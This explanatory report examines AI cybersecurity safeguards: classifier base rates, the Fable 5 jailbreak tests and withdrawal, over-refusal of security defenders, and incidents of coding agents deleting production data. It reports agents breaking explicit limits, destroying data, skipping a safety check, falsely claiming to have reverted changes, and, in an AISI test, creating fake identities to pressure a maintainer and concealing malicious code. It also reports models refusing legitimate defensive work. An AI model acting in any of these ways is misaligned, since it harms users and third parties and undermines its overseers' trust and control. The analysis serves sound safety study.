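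Judging a session costs more than judging a message. A guardrail that rereads everything after each step has to process the first message again and again. If every step adds the same amount of text, the total over n steps is

n(n + 1) / 2

times the amount in one step. For a session of 100 steps, that comes to 5,050 units of text instead of 100. A company could check less often or keep a running summary, but the check might then come too late, or the summary might omit the detail that connects two harmless-looking requests.

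Timing also limits what a session monitor can prevent, because it can act only once there is enough evidence, and by then the agent will have completed the earlier steps. A late block can still interrupt a live intrusion, but if the goal is malware, the user keeps whatever the agent has already written.

Even a whole session may be too small a unit to monitor. In the espionage case, the attackers' software kept track of the plan and carried results from one session to another. A monitor that checked each session separately would have had the same difficulty as a classifier that checks each message separately. Anthropic had to connect activity over time and across accounts, and it was still finding accounts to ban days after the first detection.

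Looking at more activity does not make it easier to interpret. Several operations per second is good evidence that no person is typing the requests, but many honest programmers now leave agents running unattended. A security firm's authorised test can also involve long chains of hacking tasks run at machine speed, much as the espionage did. Guru and colleagues do not say how often their new signals would flag such a firm by mistake.

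## Misuse classifiers, false alarms and vetted access

Security firms and attackers send many of the same requests, so a guardrail that stops attackers will often stop defenders too. AI companies manage much of this trade-off through misuse classifiers, which they can adjust without retraining the main model. In June 2026, a reported way around the classifiers on Anthropic's newest model led the US government to impose export controls that took the model off the market for nearly three weeks.

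### What a classifier reads and what happens when it fires

A misuse classifier is usually smaller than the model it guards. It scores how dangerous a request or reply appears, and the system flags anything above a threshold the company chooses.

Claude Fable 5 is a well-documented example. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both are built on the same model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that secure critical software. Fable 5 was for general use, so its guardrails had to keep the public from using the model's hacking skills.

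Its classifiers work in two stages, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. A probe first screens the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A second classifier makes the final decision about anything the probe flags. Ball and colleagues' theorems don't rule out such a probe, since a disguised request might still produce recognisable activations once the model has decoded it.

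When the classifiers block a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. The agent's session can then continue, with the weaker model handling that step. Anthropic can also set the classifiers to block a request without passing it to another model. The Hacker News (2026) reported that with this setting, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of attack tasks. The test did not include attempts to evade the classifiers.

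Attackers can also target the weaker fallback model. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that in Anthropic's own attack tests on the next version, Fable 5.1, every successful break ran on the fallback model. That is tolerable if the fallback model adds little to what attackers can already do, which is the assumption behind the design.

### Why most alarms are false

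Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If 1,000 of a million requests are malicious, a classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 950 malicious requests and 9,990 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 malicious requests | 950 | 50 |
| 999,000 other requests | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged requests, about 9%, are malicious. To make half of the flags correct without missing more attacks, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.095%.

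Screening requests in two stages takes less compute. Suppose a fast probe flags 98% of the 1,000 malicious requests and 10% of the 999,000 harmless ones, and passes these 980 malicious and 99,900 harmless requests to a slower classifier. If that classifier flags 97% of the malicious requests it receives and 10% of the harmless ones, it flags about 951 malicious requests and 9,990 harmless ones, almost the same result as before. But it processes only about 101,000 requests instead of a million. It cannot recover the 20 malicious requests that the probe missed.

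Lowering the threshold catches more attacks, but the number of false alarms for each extra attack caught rises. If a stricter setting caught 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would stop 40 more attacks and raise 39,960 more false alarms, or 999 for each extra attack. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an attack does compared with a false alarm. A false alarm does less harm if the flagged request goes to a weaker model instead of being rejected.

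Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. It gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier launch, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic said it expected the false alarms to frustrate users.

The Hacker News reported that a fallback occurred in under 5% of sessions. This figure includes correct blocks as well as mistakes, so the share of sessions disrupted by false alarms can be no higher. It is not directly comparable to the 1% in the worked example, because one session can contain many requests.

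### Where Anthropic draws the boundary

Because a request or program often does not reveal its purpose, Anthropic's classifiers sort requests mainly by what the result could do. A list that Anthropic published after the launch has four categories:

- Prohibited use includes writing malware, disabling security software and sending stolen data out of its owner's control. Anthropic intends to block all of it.
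- High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission, and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. Anthropic blocks these for Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it trusts.
- Low-risk dual use includes finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests, but blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin.
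- Benign use includes debugging, secure coding, fixing known vulnerabilities and taking malware apart to see how it works. Any block here is probably a false alarm.

Some of these boundaries are subtle. Debugging malware is prohibited but analysing it is benign, so a classifier must distinguish someone repairing a password stealer from someone trying to understand one. Both may paste in the same program and ask why a function fails.

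Searching for vulnerabilities is even harder to classify. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that no other widely available model can find, but not from finding ordinary ones. A user who asks the agent to check a project for security flaws may not know which kind it contains. How hard a flaw is to find may become clear only after the model has found it, so the request alone gives a classifier little information. A classifier that reads the reply would have to determine whether a weaker model could have found the same flaw.

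### Tests at the launch

Anthropic and outside groups tried to break these safeguards before and around the launch. SC Media reported the main results from Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks.

| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacks | 400 turns, with a chance to rewind after a block | 5.4% attack success, against 56.6% for Opus 4.8 |
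| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each limited to a simpler task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Unnamed partner | 30 public jailbreak techniques, single requests | No harmful compliance |
| 10a Labs | 20 hours, using Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards | Failed to create ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days, using Opus 4.8 with an earlier version of the safeguards | Exploited a Firefox vulnerability |
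| UK AI Security Institute | About two days on the final version | Jailbreaks for single requests and for several steps, but no complete long task |

The automated attacks succeeded about a tenth as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautions that the tasks were mostly simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server. It also says it had seen no successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks. The 5.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a real intrusion would succeed, and is more useful for comparing the two models.

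The chance to rewind makes this a more demanding test than a set of single requests. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A real classifier tends to block similar requests for similar reasons, so repeated attempts on it are not independent. Each blocked attempt also gives the company evidence about the account. Anthropic began keeping business customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days as a safety measure, which lets it look back for patterns of blocked attempts.

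The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made the most progress against the final version. Within a few hours it found a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days it extended the method to malicious tasks involving several tool calls, which is closer to how an attacker would use a coding agent. It did not get the model to complete a long attack. The institute described the results as interim and warned that these times do not show how Fable 5 compares with other models.

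Anthropic says no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The institute's method worked on a class of questions and some sequences of actions, so whether that claim holds depends partly on how wide the range has to be. After the launch, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the safeguards had been bypassed. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reported that Anthropic disputed one such claim, saying the technique did not bypass the classifiers at all.

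### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. After learning of the report, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after the launch.

The order barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. It took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

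Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, objected that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be about a jailbreak, which it described as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that if every company had to recall a product over one narrow jailbreak, the release of new models would stop.

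Anthropic then tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Several, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic names could reproduce the single exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. On this evidence, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get from other models.

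That evidence shows what attackers gained in those cases, but not whether the safeguards worked. Anthropic lists exploit writing as high-risk dual use, which Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block, but in one case they did not. Anthropic calls the reported behaviour borderline and says it involved only routine defensive work. Its argument also rests on its own tests, and the government has not published its reasoning in comparable detail.

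Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases, the model might provide information too general to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

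The figure of over 99% applies to the technique in the report, and a new technique could get past the classifier more often. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The fix therefore shifted some of the burden from security specialists to ordinary programmers, whose requests may have had nothing to do with the reported jailbreak.

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. According to paddo, users then complained that it had become less capable, until an outside benchmarking firm found that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

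### How serious is a jailbreak?

The dispute was largely about whether any successful bypass of a model's safeguards should count as a serious failure. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifier, but only for requests in the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones, and not for the core behaviour the company wants to block. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them.

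The safety margin can also limit what a jailbreak achieves. Because the classifier blocks requests well short of the dangerous ones, someone who gets slightly past it may gain only an answer that Anthropic would have liked to allow anyway. Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor.

It also proposed a severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

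| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools can do the same | It significantly speeds up even expert attackers |
| Breadth | It works only for a narrow target | It works across many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already well known and available online |

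The reviewer adds the scores to get a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the provisional level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they cannot lower it.

A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores are. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model would have been dangerous if it had found the flaw before anyone else could, but finding it today gives an attacker nothing because every security scanner detects it.

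By that rule, the jailbreak in Amazon's report would probably be at CJS-0 too. The rule sensibly avoids panic over information that anyone can get, but it depends on testing a jailbreak thoroughly. A technique that a researcher demonstrates on easy flaws might also work on harder ones that weaker models would miss, and then its score should be much higher. Anthropic says the reported technique exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos models, but a score based only on a reporter's examples could easily be too low.

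The baseline also shifts as other companies release better models, so more of what Fable 5 can do will count as no gain, even though an attacker could still do the same damage with it. The scale measures how much one company's failure adds to the existing danger, which helps in deciding whether to withdraw that company's model but is less useful for deciding how much danger to accept from the industry as a whole.

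### What false alarms cost defenders

Security specialists complained about Fable 5 as soon as it came out. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, said it rejected anything even loosely related to hacking, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, said that asking it to "write secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards. Anthropic's list puts secure coding in the benign category, so this was a false alarm by the company's own standard.

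In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in older models. They studied 2,390 single-message conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. The refusals came from the models themselves, so the study does not measure the newer classifiers, but models and classifiers both have to judge a defender by much the same text.

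The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models most often refused requests to harden systems against attack (43.8%) and analyse malware (34.3%), and never refused requests to analyse logs. Campbell and colleagues used text patterns to identify refusals and counted vague, generic advice as refusal, so some of the 291 were unhelpful answers rather than outright rejections.

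Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other requests. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but they sorted existing requests by keyword rather than writing matched pairs. The requests with those words may well have asked for more sensitive things, so the words themselves may not explain the whole difference.

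The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned the competition or otherwise claimed authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed those claims but kept the tasks the same, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, so the claims themselves seem to have made refusal more likely.

The study's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests that combined security vocabulary with a claim of authorisation, comes from very few conversations. The published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 conversations contained the security vocabulary, and that about ten of those also claimed authorisation. A few different answers would have changed the refusal rate substantially.

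Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a random refused request above a random accepted one, so guessing would score 50%. A predictor using security words and claims of authorisation scored 57%, while one using a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 83%. The models seem to have reacted to a request's general resemblance to an attack, and a simple list of forbidden words would not reproduce their decisions.

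A claim that anyone can make up deserves little weight, but a model should count it against the user only if attackers make it more often than honest users do. That may be true among the general public but not in a student competition. A company that deploys a defensive agent has a related problem, because its system prompt will naturally tell the model that it is authorized to investigate attacks. If the model treats that statement as suspicious, the agent may refuse partway through an incident, with nobody there to rephrase the request.

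Campbell and colleagues argue that attackers avoid this burden by using models without safety training, but such models may not give them much of an advantage. *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) compared ordinary DeepSeek and GLM models with versions that others had altered to reduce refusals, using two sets of security tasks. The only clear benefit was on one set, where the altered GLM completed 36 of 120 tasks and the original completed 22. The two GLM versions tied on the other set, and the differences between the DeepSeek versions were small and uncertain on both.

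Their analysis of excerpts from the runs did not link GLM's extra successes to refusals by the original. The excerpts were incomplete, so the original may still have refused at times. The test also used openly released models without an outside classifier like Fable 5's, so it is weak evidence of what defenders lose when a company blocks its strongest model.

Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends Anthropic's use of strict classifiers, arguing that Anthropic was never going to give everyone Mythos 5. Without the classifiers, people would have had to use Opus 4.8 all the time instead of in roughly 5% of cases. This is a good argument for releasing Fable 5 despite many false alarms, at least for people whose work is mostly unrelated to security. A security researcher whose requests nearly all triggered the classifiers gained much less.

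### Fewer blocks in newer models

The effect of false alarms became easier to measure in September 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again shared an underlying model, and published their scores side by side. According to paddo, Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents working at the command line, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

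The system card for that release describes one way to block fewer legitimate requests. Anthropic designed the safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as before, except that Fable 5.1 would allow people to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Because such a change alters what is allowed, a subsequent fall in blocks does not by itself mean the classifier has become better at telling attackers from defenders. Anthropic similarly redrew the limits of Fable 5's biology safeguards so that they would block many fewer harmless requests.

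Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across Claude's chat, coding and office products. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1.

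If so, the improvement is large, but most of the remaining blocks could still be mistakes. In the worked example, removing 55% of the 10,940 flags would leave 4,923. Even if the classifier still caught all 950 malicious requests, about 81% of its flags would be false alarms. Anthropic's percentages compare one version with the next, so they are not enough to calculate either version's false alarm rate.

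OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its September model, responded more safely to harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. The comparison used difficult examples drawn from real use and from people trying to break the model. Those examples cover many kinds of harm, so the result does not show how often Astra refuses to help network defenders. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced security work such as creating proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a vulnerability is real.

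### Vetted access and its costs

Both companies have responded to the defenders by offering vetted access. Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its public models block most cybersecurity work. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access with fewer blocks, depending on the work they do. All three tiers give access to Anthropic's most capable models, including Mythos.

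OpenAI began more narrowly with GPT-6 Astra. It gave its most advanced hacking abilities first to a group of testers, with wider defensive access to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Outsiders therefore could not check who had received access or whether the selection was fair.

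The case for vetting follows from the base rates. If identity checks reduced malicious requests from 1,000 in a million to 10 in a million, the same classifier would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, more than 1,000 for every attack it stopped. It would be reasonable to relax the classifier for vetted users, since it would mostly interrupt honest people.

But the few attackers who remain would have a stronger tool than the public has. An attacker might steal a verified employee's login or work at a verified firm. Vetting establishes who holds an account and usually their occupation, but not the purpose of each request.

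Companies deal with part of this risk by watching vetted users more closely. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes users accepting more surveillance in exchange for access without the usual filters. Security work can involve a client's secrets or details of an unpatched flaw, so some firms may not be able to accept those terms. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that organisations in regulated industries would need to know exactly what data Anthropic kept before using these models on sensitive systems.

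Vetting also suits established organisations better than students or independent researchers, who may have trouble proving their credentials. The students in the competition that Campbell and colleagues studied were legitimate defenders only for the duration of an exercise, and a programme that checks employers might have no category for them. Vetting offers little to ordinary programmers, whose debugging requests trigger false alarms only because they resemble security work.

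Anthropic extends some of this access without verifying each organisation. Pogorelec reports that Claude Enterprise customers, even those outside the verification programme, can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they are fixed. The product limits what customers can ask the model to do, so Anthropic has less need to judge their intentions. But it would not help a defender who needs to test whether a flaw in a live system is exploitable.

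Vetting a user does not cover everything the user's agent reads. A verified firm's agent can still open a malicious README or load a poisoned skill file. If the firm is allowed to write exploits, a planted instruction to write one may look like normal work, and a classifier that might have blocked it for an ordinary customer may let it through.

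## Agents that disregard their users' instructions

Users can write their own guardrails. For example, a user might tell an agent never to touch a production database, which holds the live data that customers depend on. Agents have deleted production data despite such instructions, although the user wasn't trying to misuse the agent and no outsider was attacking it.

### Why a written instruction enforces nothing

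A user's instruction, like a system prompt, only influences what the model tries to do, and so does everything else in the prompt. Telling the model "Don't touch the production database" makes it less likely to request a database reset, but an error message that recommends a reset can raise the likelihood. If the model does request the reset, only a permission rule, an approval prompt or a sandbox can stop it.

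Models follow most clear instructions, but agents make a great many tool calls. Suppose, with invented figures, that one call in 10,000 breaks an instruction. If the calls were independent, the chance of at least one violation in 5,000 calls would be

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

An instruction also has no effect if it isn't in the model's context. The harness's summary of a long session can leave it out, and some instructions never load. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) describes a Claude Code user who kept safety rules in a project's subfolders. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with its file-reading tool. The agent edited files through shell commands instead, so it worked without the rules. By the time the user noticed a corrupted file days later, it had reached the backups.

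Yan reconstructed 30 public incidents involving the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In five of them, someone had relied on a written instruction as if the software enforced it. One user told Gemini CLI, in effect, to leave recent notes alone and to show the old ones before deleting them. The agent deleted thousands of current notes that had no backup. Yan counts this partly as a misunderstanding, because the user's unpunctuated request could be read in more than one way.

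In 17 other incidents, a real control existed, but the user could not see what it covered. Only three involved a real control that failed even though the user had understood it correctly. Yan chose cases with detailed records and was the only person to classify them, so these numbers are not failure rates. They suggest that even experienced developers have trouble telling which of their restrictions the software enforces.

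An order to stop is also just text that the agent has to interpret. When one Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" while the agent was making unrequested edits, it stopped editing but then ran a command to undo its changes, without checking whether the command would also destroy unsaved work. None of the 30 reports describes a user noticing the problem before the harmful action began, and in 16 the user noticed only after the damage was done.

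### Two deleted databases

The best-known case involves Replit, a company whose coding agent builds and runs programs online. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using the agent in a 12-day experiment. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the program. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the entire database.

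The agent falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the data, making restoration impossible. In a later post quoted by LatestLY, he wrote that the rollback had worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, NDTV reported, promised a refund and an investigation. Fortune (2025) listed the changes that followed: automatic separation of development databases from production ones, better rollback, and a planning-only mode for the agent. Tom's Hardware reported that Replit also intended to enforce code freezes. Separating the databases is the most reliable of these fixes, because an agent that ignores a freeze still can't delete data it has no connection to.

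A similar accident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment (a copy of the system used for testing) when it encountered mismatched credentials. It found an access token and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the production database and its recent backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

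PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent for an explanation. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* quotes the reply, in which the agent listed the principles it had violated. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, had run a destructive command that nobody requested, and had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution about details that came from the chatbot.

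The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). At first the newest usable backup was three months old, and Crane spent hours helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. PocketOS eventually got the data back. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) credits Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, with helping to restore it.

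TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed Railway more than the model. Railway had allowed a single call to delete a volume without confirmation, stored the backups on the same volume as the data, and issued tokens that worked across environments. A human employee who made the same wrong guess would have done the same damage. But if the agent's account of its rules is accurate, those rules should have prevented the call however Railway's systems were set up.

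### Later cases and Anthropic's own log

Several later incidents look more like the agent mistaking which environment it was working in. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, published on the Russian site SecurityLab on 30 July, that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

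In September a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) adds that the developer had explicitly told it to change only a test copy. The likely cause, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, was a junction, a link that makes a folder stored in one place also appear in another. A command aimed at the test copy could have followed the link into the real project. If so, the agent broke the instruction while apparently trying to follow it. The evidence is thin because the story rests on a post that its author has since deleted, as TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* points out.

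Cross also describes an accident on 4 November, when William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted his syllabus for the term and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them from Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach.

Another developer lost a 700-gigabyte home directory while testing safeguards against deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a variable collision, in which one name in a script refers to the wrong thing. The article adds that an automatic safety measure had already switched the session to Claude Opus 4.8, which may have contributed. If so, handing flagged requests to a weaker model can put users' files at risk as well as inconvenience them, since the weaker model may make more mistakes with the same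 access.

Companies also see incidents that never reach the news. In its account of auto mode, Anthropic mentions three from an internal log:

- An agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote git branches, which are lines of work stored on a shared server.
- An agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster.
- An agent attempted migrations, which are changes to a database's structure, on a production database.

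Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, though the first sounds at least as much like a misunderstanding. The two are hard to separate. In a related example from the same log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it prepared to delete a batch of remote ones, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another example, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else.

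Both requests were vague, and the agent could have asked the user to clarify each one. In a less innocent example, a deployment command failed a safety check, so the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check. Auto mode's classifier is meant to catch such actions. Anthropic does not publish how many incidents the log contains or how many sessions produced them.

### Bug reports and ordinary sessions

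In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) looked for failures in 16,586 issues posted on the public pages of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures during everyday work. The agent broke an explicit constraint or instruction in 40.4% of these incidents, carried out a destructive operation in 24.5% and got around an access restriction in 18.3%. An incident could belong to several categories.

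In one incident, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. It then falsely claimed to have reversed the change. Al Hasan and Biswas call such false claims "deception" and count them in 15.7% of incidents, but they use the word to describe what the agent wrote and make no claim about intent.

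Nearly 60% of the 547 incidents were rated high or critical in severity. Few people report an agent that followed instructions or made a trivial mistake, so the figures describe the failures that people complain about and do not measure how likely a failure is in any one session.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied ordinary sessions instead. They used a language model to search 20,574 sessions that developers had made public, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38% of these episodes, close to Al Hasan and Biswas's share. But in 90.5% of the episodes, the only harm was extra effort for the developer and lost trust. Only 11 episodes (0.07%), or about one for every 1,900 sessions, caused damage that was hard to reverse.

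The two studies are compatible because many broken instructions are minor, such as a request to stop asking for confirmation, while people use bug trackers to report the rare damaging ones. Most of the 11 severe episodes involved an agent crossing an explicit limit on what it was allowed to do. In one, the agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work the developer had not yet committed.

The figure of 11 is uncertain. The language model that rated the damage matched human experts on only 64% of a sample. Tang and colleagues could find only problems that a developer mentioned in the conversation, so they would have missed a deleted file that someone quietly restored. People who publish their sessions may also be less likely than other developers to have an agent working on a company's live data.

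From February 2025 to April 2026, episodes per user message fell, but broken constraints made up a growing share of them. Agents seem to have improved faster at writing correct code than at staying within stated limits. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because it is easier during training to check whether code passes its tests than to measure whether an agent followed a developer's particular wishes.

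### Extra files and deleted files

Controlled tests can measure how often agents overstep, but a single rate may combine trivial and serious acts. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built about 7,400 tasks from 115 real software projects. The tasks include writing a missing function, moving or deleting files, and running or testing code. Eleven measures record whether the agent did something outside the task, such as altering unrelated code, or failed at the task itself. Software checks seven of them by comparing the project before and after the run, and a language model checks the other four by reading the logs.

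Do and colleagues ran ten combinations of agent and model. These are the lowest and highest rates among the ten for two of the measures:

| Task | Left unrequested files behind | Deleted files without being asked |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0–10.3% | 0–0.5% |
| Moving and deleting files | 0–6.5% | 3.5–24.0% |
| Running and testing code | 2.5–79.0% | 0–3.5% |

The 79% figure is for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which deleted nothing without being asked in the same tasks. The extra files were typically test scripts and drafts, which a user can easily delete. Claude Code averaged 19% across all eleven measures for running and testing code, and nearly three-quarters of that came from two measures: leaving extra files, and reading too few or too many of the project's files. An average like this is a poor measure of the danger to a user's data.

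Deletions were common only in tasks that required moving or deleting files. In one of these tasks, the agent had to find and remove a file that did not belong in a folder, and some agents removed the wrong file because they had not checked how the files depended on each other. This error is harmful, but it is different from deleting files during an unrelated repair.

One combination made unnecessary changes to the computing environment in 53% of runs. This measure includes both mild and serious acts, from installing an extra package, which is usually harmless, to running `git checkout`, which can overwrite unsaved work.

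Do and colleagues also tested whether written rules would help. They added advice to the prompt, such as to inspect the relevant files before acting, and ran two agents, smolagents and OpenHands, with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average rate went from 12.8% to 13.0% in smolagents and from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands. Unrequested deletions rose from 3.3% to 5.0% in smolagents and fell from 7.0% to 4.5% in OpenHands.

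Combining selected rules with specialised tools worked better, reducing the averages to 6.1% and 12.3%. One tool could edit only a single function, which limited the agent's ability to change anything else. OpenHands improved less, partly because its agent could still use the ordinary file editor and the shell.

The written rules in this test were general advice, and an explicit ban such as "never delete anything" might work better. All the models tested date from 2025, and newer ones might follow either kind of rule more reliably. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that another paragraph of warnings will make an agent safer.

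### Attacks that nobody asked for

In July 2026, agents attacked real people and organisations during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

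In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several false identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Agents also sent malicious files to real people, and one left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

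The conditions were far more permissive than those for ordinary users. AISI had deliberately allowed access to the open internet, and the developers' misuse classifiers for hacking were off. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, because some agents behaved the same way when they had the information they needed.

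Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%) included an out-of-scope action. This is not a reliable estimate of the rate elsewhere, because the runs all used the same unusual task and were not independent, since some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

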